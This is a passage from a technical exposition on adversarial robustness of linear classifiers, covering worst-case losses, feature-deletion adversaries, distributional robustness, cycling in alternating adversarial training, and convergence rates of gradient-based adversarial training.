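Since the classes are not separable, any classifier misclassifies at least one example. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge, so an adversary who uses the whole budget c on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖*. Splitting the budget can't do better, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

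The theorem covers more than norm budgets. The set of allowed changes to a single example must be bounded, contain zero and reach equally far in opposite directions, as every ellipsoid centred at zero does. The adversary must be able to make any change in this set to any one example. It may also change several examples at once, but only if each change comes from a scaled-down copy of the set and the scaling factors add up to at most 1.

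The equality fails when the data are separable. If the worked example were the entire training set, a Euclidean budget of 0.7 would raise its hinge loss from 0 to 0.07, far less than the 1.57 that the formula adds. The adversary uses most of the budget to bring the margin down to 1, and the loss is positive only below that point.

An ordinary support vector machine has only a weak guarantee of robustness to adversaries, because the adversary's budget is shared across all the training examples. The machine's penalty is the squared norm rather than the norm, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent after a change of constant. With 1,000 training examples and c = 0.7, the adversary can move one example by 0.7 or all of them by 0.0007 each. Moving every example by 0.7 would take a total budget of 700. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too pessimistic for noise,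 which rarely affects every example in the worst possible way at once. Separate budgets are the better model for spammers, since one spammer's edits don't use up another's budget.

### Budgets larger than the maximum margin

When the classes are separable, the outcome depends on how ε compares with γ, the largest budget under which a linear classifier can still separate the perturbed training set. Following earlier work in robust optimisation, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that γ = 1/‖w‖*, where w has the smallest dual norm among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This γ is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest example, measured in the adversary's norm, and no other linear classifier makes that distance larger.

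Li and colleagues worked out both cases for classifiers without an intercept or a separate penalty on the weights. They used the exponential loss, exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins.

- If ε is below γ, some weights keep every worst-case margin positive. Multiplying those weights by a larger and larger number drives the loss towards 0, so no finite weights minimise it.
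- If ε is above γ, the adversary can push at least one example across the boundary whatever the weights. The loss then has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖* for some λ > 0.

The second result holds because exp(−m + ε‖w‖*) = exp(ε‖w‖*) × exp(−m), so every example's loss grows by the same factor. If L(w) is the ordinary average loss, the worst-case average is exp(ε‖w‖*)L(w), and minimising it is the same as minimising its logarithm, ln L(w) + ε‖w‖*. The slope of this logarithm is zero at the solution ŵ exactly when the slope of L(w) + λ‖w‖* is zero there, with λ = εL(ŵ).

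Suppose there is one feature and two examples, for which yx is 1 and 3. Then γ = 1. With ε = 0.5, both worst-case margins stay positive, so the weight grows without limit. With ε = 1.5, the best weight is 0.549, the ordinary loss at that weight is 0.385, and λ is 1.5 × 0.385 = 0.577. When ε is 2 or more, the average of yx no longer exceeds the budget, so the best weight is 0.

The equivalent λ is never larger than ε, since the worst-case loss at ŵ can't exceed its value of 1 at w = 0. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that L1 regularisation needs a coefficient smaller than the budget. Li and colleagues say that their analysis extends to the logistic loss, but the exact match with a norm penalty may not. An attack multiplies the logistic losses of different examples by different factors, which changes their relative influence on the weights.

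### Deleting features

In Globerson and Roweis's model, the adversary may delete K features per example. Deleting feature j of example i removes its contribution yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ from the margin, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. In the worked example, the contributions are 2 and 0.5, so with K = 1 the adversary deletes the first feature and the score drops to 0.5. An adversary with a budget on the sum of changes would instead change the second feature, because it has the larger weight.

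For fixed weights, the adversary only has to sort the contributions. During training, however, the order changes with the weights, and the learner needs a form it can optimise over w. Globerson and Roweis start from an integer problem. Let aⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j of example i and 0 otherwise. The most it can take off the margin is

sᵢ = max over a of Σⱼ aⱼyᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, with every aⱼ equal to 0 or 1 and Σⱼ aⱼ = K.

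They then relax the problem by allowing any aⱼ between 0 and 1. The maximum stays the same because a linear function over this set reaches its maximum at a corner, where each aⱼ is 0 or 1.

The relaxed problem still multiplies a by w, and it is a maximisation inside the learner's minimisation. Linear programming duality turns it into a minimisation with the same value:

sᵢ = min over zᵢ and vᵢ of Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, with vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for every j.

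The variable zᵢ acts as a threshold, and vᵢⱼ covers the part of a contribution above it. Any permitted zᵢ and vᵢ give an upper bound on what K deletions can remove, and the bound is exact when zᵢ is the K-th largest contribution. In the worked example, zᵢ = 0.5 with vᵢ = (1.5, 0) gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is the contribution the adversary deletes.

The learner can now minimise over everything at once:

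minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject, for every example i and feature j, to

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢw·xᵢ + tᵢ
- tᵢ ≥ Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

Here ξᵢ is the worst-case hinge loss and C sets its weight against the penalty. This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software finds the global minimum. An intercept can be included as a constant feature that the adversary may not delete. The program is large because it has a variable vᵢⱼ for each feature of each example. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, about the limit that Globerson and Roweis considered practical, there are a million such variables. A later chapter by Globerson, Teo and colleagues in *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, replaces the program with an iterative method whose computation per step grows in proportion to the size of the data.

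In the program's dual form, the weights are a combination of training examples with some features partly deleted. The adversary can thus divide its deletions among several features of the same example. The penalty depends on which features each example has, so a fixed norm of w can't reproduce it.

### Why deleting the same features everywhere is harder

Suppose the adversary has to delete the same K features from every example, as when a sensor fails. This adversary is weaker, but training against it is harder. If it could choose deletions separately for each example, it could maximise each example's loss by minimising its margin, which is a linear problem. Instead it has to maximise the sum of the losses, and a deletion that lowers one example's margin may raise another's. The sum of hinge losses is convex in a, and maximising a convex function is generally hard because every corner of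 the permitted set may be a local maximum.

The worst deletion differs from example to example, unlike the worst shared shift of one class under a norm budget, which was the same for every example in the class. As a result, evaluating the learner's objective can mean trying every possible set of K features, even though the problem is still convex in w. Globerson and Roweis found that K often had to be about 10, which gives more than 10²² sets for images of 784 pixels.

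### Sparse weights or dense weights

Per-feature bounds and deletions have opposite effects on the weights. Three classifiers each give a score of 1 to an example with label +1 and x = (1, 0.5). The last three columns show the example's score after each attack.

| Weights | Each feature moves by up to 0.5 | Euclidean change of 0.5 | One feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
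| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Each classifier is the best possible against one of the three attacks. Under per-feature bounds, the adversary can exploit every weight, so the learner should use only the feature with the most signal per unit of weight. Under deletion, the learner should make the two contributions equal, so that losing either one does the same damage.

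With many examples, per-feature bounds impose a threshold on each feature. If the learner raises a weight from 0 to a small positive t, example i gains t yᵢxᵢⱼ of margin and the adversary takes back εt. The new weight helps only if the average of yᵢxᵢⱼ, weighted by the slope of each example's loss, exceeds ε. The same holds for negative weights with the signs reversed. Features that meet neither condition keep a weight of exactly 0. A Euclidean budget has no such threshold when other weights are already in use, because a very small new weight then barely changes the length of w.

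In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) prepare for deletion by seeking dense weights. They cap the size of every weight instead of penalising the sum of squares, so the classifier can't put most of its weight on one feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly in training. In the example with x = (1, 0.5), the smallest cap that still allows a score of 1 gives weights of (⅔, ⅔). After the worst deletion, the cap alone therefore keeps a score of only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for weights of (0.5, 1).

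Dekel and Shamir's training constraints address deletion directly. Each feature has a value that reflects its importance, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. The required margin grows with the total value of the features that survive. With 100 features worth 1 each and N = 20, the classifier has to reach a margin of 1 on any 80 surviving features and 1.25 when all 100 are present. Listing every case would take more than 10²⁰ constraints per example. Dekel and Shamir use a relaxation and duality, much as Globerson and Roweis do, to get a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The program is exact when every feature is worth 0 or 1. For other values, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao show in the longer version of the paper, *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (2009), that the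 program's optimal loss is too high by at most the cap on the weights, provided the inputs have norm at most 1.

### Adversaries who move the whole distribution

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, let the adversary replace the training data with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε. This distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how far the features move plus a set amount for changing labels. If labels cannot change, the worst-case logistic loss is the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖*. The penalty is outside the loss because the adversary can move a tiny share of the data very far, to where the loss rises by almost 1 for each unit of margin lost. For the worked example with per-feature distances, the result is 0.079 + 2.1 = 2.18, compared with 0.513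 when the example can move by at most 0.7. With a suitable ε, the true distribution is within ε of the training data with high probability, which gives the model a statistical guarantee. But for large samples, halving that ε takes 2ᵈ times as much data with d features, or about a million times as much with 20. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) combines these changes to the distribution with attacks on individual examples.

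### Kernel feature spaces

Kernel methods apply a linear classifier to transformed features φ(x), of which there may be infinitely many. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb φ(x) instead of x, which makes the inner problem linear again. For a prediction g(x) and the squared loss, the worst case is (|y − g(x)| + ε‖g‖)², where ‖g‖ is the norm of the weights in the transformed space. The dual-norm formula covers the hinge and logistic losses in the same way. This worst case is an upper bound for attacks on the input, provided they move φ(x) by no more than ε. The bound can be loose, because many points in the transformed space correspond to no input. With the Gaussian kernel, for example, every φ(x) has length 1, but the adversary can change that length. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness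 and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, used the Gaussian kernel for a counterexample to a theorem of Xu and colleagues that directly linked perturbations of x to perturbations of φ(x). *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) criticises earlier defences in the transformed space as often too conservative, and instead trains against an approximate bound on the loss from changes to the input.

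## What happens when attacker and learner re-optimise in turn

The formula for the worst-case loss accounts for the adversary's reply to every choice of weights. A learner can also train without it by reacting to one attack at a time, as in the algorithm for the game with movement costs. The learner first fits a classifier in the ordinary way. The two then alternate: the adversary attacks the current classifier, and the learner refits fully to the attacked examples. Each attack starts from the original examples.

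Game theorists call this procedure alternating best responses. It is an idealised form of adversarial training, in which the learner trains on inputs perturbed to maximise the current model's loss. In practice the learner usually takes a few gradient steps each round instead of refitting fully. The weakness of full refitting is that the learner treats the latest attack as permanent, although the adversary will change it as soon as the weights change.

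### A cycle with one feature

Suppose the only feature is 0.5 for every positive example and −0.5 for every negative one. The adversary may move it by up to 1. The learner uses the hinge loss with no intercept and a light penalty on the weight (λ ≤ 0.125).

| Round | Positive class after the attack | Refitted weight | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 (no attack) | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0% |
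| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2 | 0% |

The first weight is positive, so the adversary moves the positive class down by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the negative class up to 0.5. The classes have now swapped sides, so the learner fits a negative weight. Against a negative weight, the adversary does the most damage by moving each class in the opposite direction. The positive class goes from its original 0.5 to 1.5, and the learner's weight turns positive again. From then on the weight alternates between −2 and 0.67.

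Each refit reduces the loss on the current training data to 0. But against the next attack, the loss is 4 for the weight of −2 and 1.33 for the weight of 0.67. A weight of 0 would give a loss of 1 whatever the adversary did. Robust accuracy is 0% in every round, and clean accuracy depends on which round training stops in.

The cycle occurs only if the budget is larger than the class mean. With a budget of 0.3, the attack moves the positive class only to 0.2. The refitted weight is still positive, so the adversary's best attack stays the same and the procedure settles after one round.

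### Why the signs flip

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that the same thing happens with many features. They make these assumptions:

- The two class means of each feature are opposite: μᵢ for the positive class and −μᵢ for the negative class.
- The features are independent of each other once the label is known.
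- The learner minimises the expected hinge loss plus a squared-norm penalty, without an intercept.
- The adversary can move each feature of each example by up to ε.

They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means the adversary can cancel its mean or push it to the other side of zero. By their first theorem, a positive weight on such a feature becomes zero or negative after the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive.

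The proof follows the one-feature example. When the weight is positive, the attack lowers the feature's mean for the positive class to μᵢ − ε, which is at most 0, so on average a positive weight no longer favours the correct label. Because the hinge loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others, setting that weight to zero can't raise the expected loss, and it lowers the penalty. The best refit therefore doesn't give the feature a positive weight. Without independence, this step can fail, because a feature that is useless or misleading by itself can still reduce the loss by cancelling noise in another feature.

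### When the weights never settle

The theorem allows the next weight to be zero, so the oscillation could still die out. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for a particular family of data by showing that the classifier keeps relying on non-robust features. In this family, one feature takes only the values +1 and −1 and matches the label with probability p. An attacker with a small budget can't reverse its sign. The other d features can have any distribution with a positive mean μⱼ below the budget. Each may predict the label only weakly, but together they can predict it better than the first feature does.

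Let M be the square root of the sum of the μⱼ², and let σ be an upper bound on the features' standard deviations, taken to be at least 1. In the notation used here (Balcan and colleagues halve the penalty, so their λ is twice this one), the weights never converge if ε exceeds 2μⱼ for every weak feature and

p < 1 − σ/(2M) − λ/(2M²) − σ/(2√λ).

The regularisation strength must therefore be large compared with the variance of the features but small compared with M², which grows with the number of weak features. For instance, 10,000 features with means of 0.1 and standard deviations of 1 give M = 10. With λ = 25, the right side is 0.725, so the theorem covers a first feature that is correct 70% of the time.

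The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of the squared weight that falls on non-robust features:

(1 − ε)² / ((1 − ε)² + Σ(μⱼ + ε)²).

In this example, with ε = 0.25, that minimum share is less than 0.05%. Any positive share rules out convergence, because the signs keep flipping and the total weight can't shrink to zero. But such a small minimum gives little information about how widely the weights swing or how much the swings reduce accuracy.

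### An equilibrium the procedure does not find

The same game always has a Nash equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues construct one. The adversary moves every robust feature by the full ε towards the decision boundary. It moves each non-robust feature by μᵢ, which makes that feature's mean zero in both classes. The learner's best response gives the non-robust features no weight, since they no longer help a linear classifier on average.

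The adversary stops at zero even when its budget allows it to go further, because going further would reverse the feature's meaning, and a reversed feature is as informative as the original to a learner who refits. In the one-feature example, a shift of 1 leaves the classes at −0.5 and 0.5, which a weight of −2 separates perfectly, while a shift of 0.5 leaves both at 0, where no weight helps. The adversary loses nothing by stopping there, because once the weight is 0, every shift of that feature does the same damage.

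All equilibria share the same classifier, although the attacks can differ. If two equilibria have weights u and v, pairing the classifier from one with the attack from the other gives another equilibrium with the same payoff, as in any zero-sum game. Both u and v are therefore best responses to the same attack. The squared-norm penalty makes that best response unique, so u = v.

Minimising the worst-case loss directly also gives this classifier. Bounding the change to each feature separately sets a threshold on that feature's weighted average signal. Because the features are independent, the threshold applies to the feature's plain mean instead, so every feature with |μᵢ| ≤ ε gets a weight of exactly zero.

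Alternating best responses can reach these weights and then move away from them. When a feature has zero weight, the adversary has many equally good choices, and only some of them keep the learner from using the feature. In Balcan and colleagues' model of adversarial training, the adversary leaves such a feature unchanged. In the one-feature example, a learner who starts at a weight of 0 would then train on the original data and move to a weight of 2.

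A feature that is robust under this definition may still be of little use after an attack. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a feature whose two class means are 2.1ε apart. Each mean is 1.05ε from zero, so the feature is robust, but the attack brings the means to within 0.1ε of each other, and the two distributions nearly coincide.

### Simulated data and handwritten digits

Balcan and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with 2,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. The strong feature was correct 70% of the time, and the budget was 0.02. They trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 1,000.

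| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating attacks and refits | 100% | 0% |
| Minimising the worst-case loss | 70% | 70% |

The weak features explain the first row. Their sum has a mean of 20 for the positive class and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it separates the unmodified classes almost perfectly. But the adversary can shift that mean by 40, to −20. A classifier trained to minimise the worst-case loss therefore gives these features very little weight and relies on the strong one, which the adversary can't reverse. Clean accuracy falls by 30 points and robust accuracy rises by 70.

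With one feature, clean accuracy collapses in alternate rounds. It did not with 2,000 features, probably because their weights can change sign in different rounds. The attack moves a feature's mean to −0.01 if its weight was positive and to 0.03 if its weight was negative. The new positive weights therefore tend to be larger in magnitude than the new negative ones, as Balcan and colleagues observed, and these larger weights have the correct sign for unmodified data.

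The non-convergence theorem does not cover this experiment. The simplified version requires a budget of more than twice the weak features' mean, and the budget here is exactly twice. The general version has no such requirement, but its condition on p fails by a wide margin because the terms subtracted from 1 total at least 4.8, mainly as a result of the weak regularisation. The weights still fluctuated from round to round, so non-convergence seems to extend well beyond the cases the theorem covers.

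The second experiment used MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, 8,000 for training and 1,500 for testing. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so these data break the theorem's assumptions too. In each of 50 rounds, Balcan and colleagues updated the weights with five gradient steps. At a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the round-to-round change in the weights under alternating training stayed around 0.3, almost three times as large as under the worst-case loss. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the worst-case loss.

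With a budget of 96/255, the figures were 0% and about 50%. At 128/255, both methods fell to 0%. That budget is just over half the pixel range, so the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then label both digits correctly.

With one gradient step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20, while the worst-case loss improved slightly with more steps. Fitting each attack more thoroughly made the classifier less robust. The first step in each round is also a gradient step on the worst-case loss, but later steps reuse an attack that may no longer be the worst one.

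Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, found a related effect in neural networks trained on small colour photographs. When they cut the learning rate partway through adversarial training, the network fitted the attacked training images much better, but its robust accuracy on new images fell. This did not happen without the cut. They attribute the fall to the network memorising non-robust features of the training images. Because this is a failure to generalise rather than a cycle, it supports the linear result only by analogy.

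### Keeping every past attack

A learner that remembered earlier attacks could not undo the last refit so easily. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied such a learner in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. It keeps the original data and every adversarial example so far, and in each round it picks any linear classifier that separates them all. They limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation to ε and assumed that ε is below γ, the largest distance a separating linear boundary can keep from the nearest example. Some linear classifier therefore withstands every attack, and it also separates everything the learner has stored.

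Even so, the learner may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features d. Charles and colleagues prove this with only two examples, a positive one at distance γ from the origin and a negative one directly opposite. For any distance r up to ε, the learner can go on choosing classifiers whose boundary is only r from the examples for at least

½ exp(c(d − 1)r²/(γ + r)²)

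rounds, where c is a constant.

The proof counts directions. Give every classifier a weight vector of length 1, and tilt each one so that its boundary is exactly r from the two original examples. When the adversary attacks a classifier w, it moves the positive example by ε in the direction −w. A later classifier w′ gives the moved example a score of

r − ε(w′·w),

which is positive as long as w′·w < r/ε. The same condition covers the negative example. Each attack therefore rules out only those tilted classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as one the learner has already tried. The learner can continue for as many rounds as there are directions whose pairwise products all stay below r/ε.

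Mathematicians call such a set of directions a spherical code. It can be very large in high dimensions, because two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. Suppose γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 0.25, so the products must stay below 0.5. With 784 features, as in a small digit image, a standard bound on random vectors shows that more than 10¹⁸ such directions exist. The learner could go through that many rounds, each time separating all past attacks and then misclassifying both examples under the next one.

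This is a worst case over both the data and the learner's choices. A learner that always picked the separator furthest from the data would find the best classifier for these two examples in the first round, before any attack. The theorem shows that fitting all past attacks is not enough, and that the rule for choosing among separators matters. Charles and colleagues also show that gradient updates need only a polynomial number of rounds to withstand attacks that use the full budget.

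### Consequences for the game with movement costs

*Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) also alternates best responses, but neither set of theorems applies directly to its algorithm. Charles and colleagues' lower bound applies to a learner that may pick any separator, whereas Liu and Chawla's learner minimises a regularised loss on the latest attack alone. Balcan and colleagues' adversary has a fixed budget and moves both classes, which keeps the class means opposite. Liu and Chawla's adversary is instead penalised for the distance it moves points and, in their experiments, shifts only the positive class.

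The movement cost can prevent a cycle only if it is high enough. The table shows the learner's successive weights at three values of this cost, in the earlier game with one positive example at x = 1, the hinge loss, no intercept, λ = 1/2 and C = 1.

| Movement cost κ | Weights in successive rounds | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, … | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 |
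| 0.05 | 1, −0.11, 0.47, −0.27, … | 0.09 |

While the example stays on the sloping part of the hinge, the adversary responds to a weight w with a shift of −w/(2κ), and the learner refits to (1 − w/(2κ))/(2λ). Each round multiplies the weight's deviation from equilibrium by −1/(4κλ), so the weights converge if κλ is above 1/4. At κ = λ = 1/2, the values Liu and Chawla give, κλ is exactly 1/4 and the weights cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. When the penalty κ on movement is small, the weight changes sign in every round, as in Balcan and colleagues' theorem.

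The outcome also depends on the loss. With the logistic loss and κ = λ = 1/2, the weights for the same example fall from 0.40 to 0.36 in one round and then barely change.

A more general condition comes from research on models that alter the data they will later be trained on, such as a credit score that changes how people borrow. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to the model, and gives examples where it otherwise alternates forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition precisely: the distance the data move per unit change in the weights must be less than the loss's strong convexity divided by its smoothness. In the one-example game, these three quantities are 1/(2κ), 2λ and 1 on the sloping part of the hinge, so the condition is again κλ > 1/4. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole hinge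 loss, which isn't smooth at its kink, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that non-smooth losses can make retraining diverge.

An adversary with a fixed budget can never meet this condition on how the data reacts, because even a tiny change that takes a weight through zero makes the attack on that feature jump from one end of its range to the other. With a penalty on movement, the attack changes gradually instead, as long as the example stays on the slope. The results on fixed budgets therefore don't show that Liu and Chawla's algorithm must fail.

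The zero-weight result also does not carry over. In Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, the adversary gains nothing by cancelling features that the classifier ignores. If there were any penalty for movement, the adversary would leave those features alone, and the learner would start to use them. At κ = 0.05, the adversary moves the example from 1 to 0.09 in equilibrium, and the weight is 0.09. With a small penalty, the adversary thus nearly cancels the feature, but the classifier still uses it.

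Liu and Chawla's stopping rule prevents endless cycling, but it can stop training at the wrong weights. In the run with κ = 0.5, the adversary's payoff, measured after the learner refits, is 0.5 both before and after the first attack. Because the payoff has not risen, the algorithm stops at a weight of 0, although the equilibrium weight is 0.5. With κ = 0.05, the payoff drops after the first attack and the algorithm stops at a weight of −0.11, which misclassifies the unmodified example.

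Liu and Chawla offer no proof that the algorithm converges, only experiments such as the two-dimensional run.

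## Gradient descent and faster solvers for the worst-case loss

Alternating refits can cycle because the learner fits each attack completely before the adversary responds. The learner can instead take one small step against the current attack, then compute a new attack before the next step. Each step follows the slope of the worst-case loss, a single convex function, so the objective stays the same even as the attack changes.

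### Danskin's theorem

Let g(w, δ) be the loss of the weights w on an input perturbed by δ, and let ψ(w) be the largest value of g(w, δ) over the permitted δ. Gradient descent on ψ requires its gradient. By Danskin's theorem, the learner can compute this gradient by finding the worst δ for the current weights, holding it fixed, and differentiating g with respect to w alone. The learner doesn't need to know how the worst δ changes as the weights change.

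For a convex loss the main part of the proof takes one line. Let δ* be the worst perturbation for w. For any other weights w′,

ψ(w′) ≥ g(w′, δ*) ≥ g(w, δ*) + ∇g(w, δ*)·(w′ − w) = ψ(w) + ∇g(w, δ*)·(w′ − w).

The first inequality holds because the adversary could still use δ* against w′, and the second because the loss is convex in the weights. The plane through ψ(w) with slope ∇g(w, δ*) therefore never rises above ψ, which makes this slope a subgradient of ψ at w. If w has only one worst perturbation, the subgradient is the ordinary gradient. When several perturbations are equally bad, ψ may have a kink at w, and each of them gives a valid subgradient.

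With the logistic loss and per-feature bounds, the resulting step is

w ← w + η × (average of pᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − ε sign(w))),

where η is the step size and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the attack. The data push each weight in the direction that helps classification, and the adversary pulls it towards zero with strength ε. For a Euclidean budget, w/‖w‖ takes the place of sign(w).

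In the one-feature example that cycled under full refits, gradient descent gets close to the best weight and stays there. The feature was 0.5 for positive examples and −0.5 for negative ones, and the budget was 1. Ignoring the light penalty, the worst-case hinge loss is 1 − 0.5w + |w|, which is lowest at w = 0. Its slope is 0.5 for positive weights and −1.5 for negative ones. With a step size of 0.1, a learner that starts at w = 2 lowers the weight by 0.05 per step until it reaches zero. After that, the weight stays between −0.05 and 0.15 and the worst-case loss stays below 1.08, whereas the refitted weights had losses of 4 and 1.33.

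The weight may never settle exactly, because the slope near a kink doesn't shrink as the weight approaches the minimum. A subgradient step can even raise the loss. It does bring the weights closer to the minimiser w* if the step is small enough, since for a convex function F with subgradient g at the current weights wₜ,

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η(F(wₜ) − F(w*)) + η²‖g‖².

The last term is the overshoot. It shrinks with the square of the step size, while the progress in the middle term shrinks linearly.

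### With a penalty on the weights

Adding λ‖w‖² to the average worst-case loss makes the objective strongly convex: at any w, it exceeds its minimum by at least λ‖w − w*‖². It then has exactly one minimiser, and that minimiser is finite whether or not the adversary can make the classes inseparable. (The penalty has to cover the intercept too, or the model has to do without one.)

The learner can get rid of the overshoot by shrinking its steps. A standard choice is a step size of 1/(λ(t + 1)) at step t. Strong convexity subtracts a further 2ηλ‖wₜ − w*‖² from the right side of the inequality above. If one divides each inequality by 2η, multiplies it by t and adds them all up, the distances cancel between successive steps, which leaves

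F(w̄) − F(w*) ≤ G²/(λ(T + 1))

after T steps. Here w̄ is an average of the weights in which step t counts t times, and G is the length of the longest subgradient. The gap to the minimum thus shrinks as 1/T, the standard rate for strongly convex functions with kinks. The squared distance from w̄ to w* is at most the gap divided by λ, so the weights converge as well as the loss.

The constant can be large. If no example is longer than R and there are d features, then under per-feature bounds G is at most 2(R + ε√d), because a perturbation that moves every feature by ε has Euclidean length ε√d. With R = 1, 784 features, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 655/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 65,000 steps. Training usually converges faster than such a bound guarantees, but the dependence on the number of features still matters.

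### Without a penalty, only the direction converges

Without the penalty, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss on data that stay separable under attack, so the weight vector keeps growing during training and can't converge. Its direction can still converge, and the direction alone determines every prediction if the classifier has no intercept.

The natural measure of a direction is its robust margin, the smallest value over the training examples of

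(yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*)/‖w‖.

The robust margin of w is the score that remains in favour of the correct label after the worst perturbation, divided by the Euclidean length of w. We write γ_ε for the largest robust margin that any direction achieves.

A Euclidean attack of size ε reduces every example's distance to the boundary by ε. The best direction is therefore the same as without an adversary, and γ_ε is γ − ε, where γ is the largest margin on unmodified data. Per-feature bounds change the best direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows that, for a single positive example x, the best direction is found by moving each feature toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. If x = (2, 0.25), the best direction is proportional to (2, 0.25) without an adversary, to (1.9, 0.15) at a budget of 0.1, and to (1.3, 0) at 0.7, where the second feature is not used.

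### From exponential to polynomial time

Charles and colleagues show that, for logistic regression under Euclidean attacks, gradient descent converges faster than the 1/√t rate that general theory guarantees for convex functions with kinks. At that rate, adversarial training would be much slower than ordinary training. The worst-case loss has a kink only at w = 0. The first step moves the weights away from zero, and every later step increases their component along the best direction, because each attacked example still has a positive score in that direction. The weights therefore never return to the kink, and the loss is smooth along their path.

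If the examples have length at most 1 and the constant step size is small enough, the worst-case loss falls as ln²(t)/t. The logarithm comes from comparing the learner with a classifier that points in the best direction and has length ln(t)/(γ − ε). That classifier has a worst-case loss of at most 1/t, and its squared distance from the starting point is ln²(t)/(γ − ε)². When the learner attacks a single random example at each step, a similar guarantee holds with high probability for the average of its weights.

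If the average worst-case loss over n examples is at most ln(2)/n, then no single example has a loss above ln 2, which is the loss on the decision boundary. The classifier therefore withstands the adversary's full budget on every training example. Reaching this average loss takes a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε).

The perceptron, which changes its weights only when it makes a mistake, gives the simplest version of the argument. In the adversarial form that Charles and colleagues analyse, the learner starts from zero and updates only when an attacked example is misclassified or on the boundary:

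w ← w + yx − εw/‖w‖.

Each update adds at least γ − ε to the component of w along the best direction, and at most (1 + ε)² to the squared length of w. After T updates the component is at least T(γ − ε) and the length is at most √T(1 + ε). The component can't exceed the length, so

T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))².

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the learner makes at most nine updates, regardless of the number of features. If a learner may pick any separator of all past attacks, the number of rounds could grow exponentially with the number of features.

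Gradient descent on unmodified data can also be slow to reach a given margin. In an example from Charles and colleagues, the only input is x = (1, 0), with a positive label, and training starts from the badly chosen weights (0, c). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t, so the margin reaches ε after about exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps. Charles and colleagues state a lower bound of exp(c/(1 − ε)), which is too high for this example. With c = 20, ε = 0.5 and a step size of 1, ordinary training needs about 100,000 steps. Adversarial training from the same start takes 11 steps, because the attack makes the useless second weight shrink while the first one grows. Starting from zero would remove this difference, because ordinary training would then find the best direction in its first step.

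Charles and colleagues also ran both methods on a small artificial data set and on measurements of two iris species, with budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its budget and then slowed down. It also reduced the ordinary loss faster than ordinary training did, although it was minimising the worst-case loss.

### Why Euclidean attacks speed up training

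Li and colleagues explain part of that last result. For the exponential loss, they proved that under Euclidean attacks the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction, as in ordinary training. After T steps the error in the direction is about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. The loss on unmodified data also falls almost exponentially faster.

The error in direction is the part of w that points sideways, divided by the length of w, so longer weights help if the sideways part doesn't grow along with them. For logistic regression, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that after t steps the component of w along the best direction is at least

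(1/γ_ε) ln(1 + ηγ_ε²t/2).

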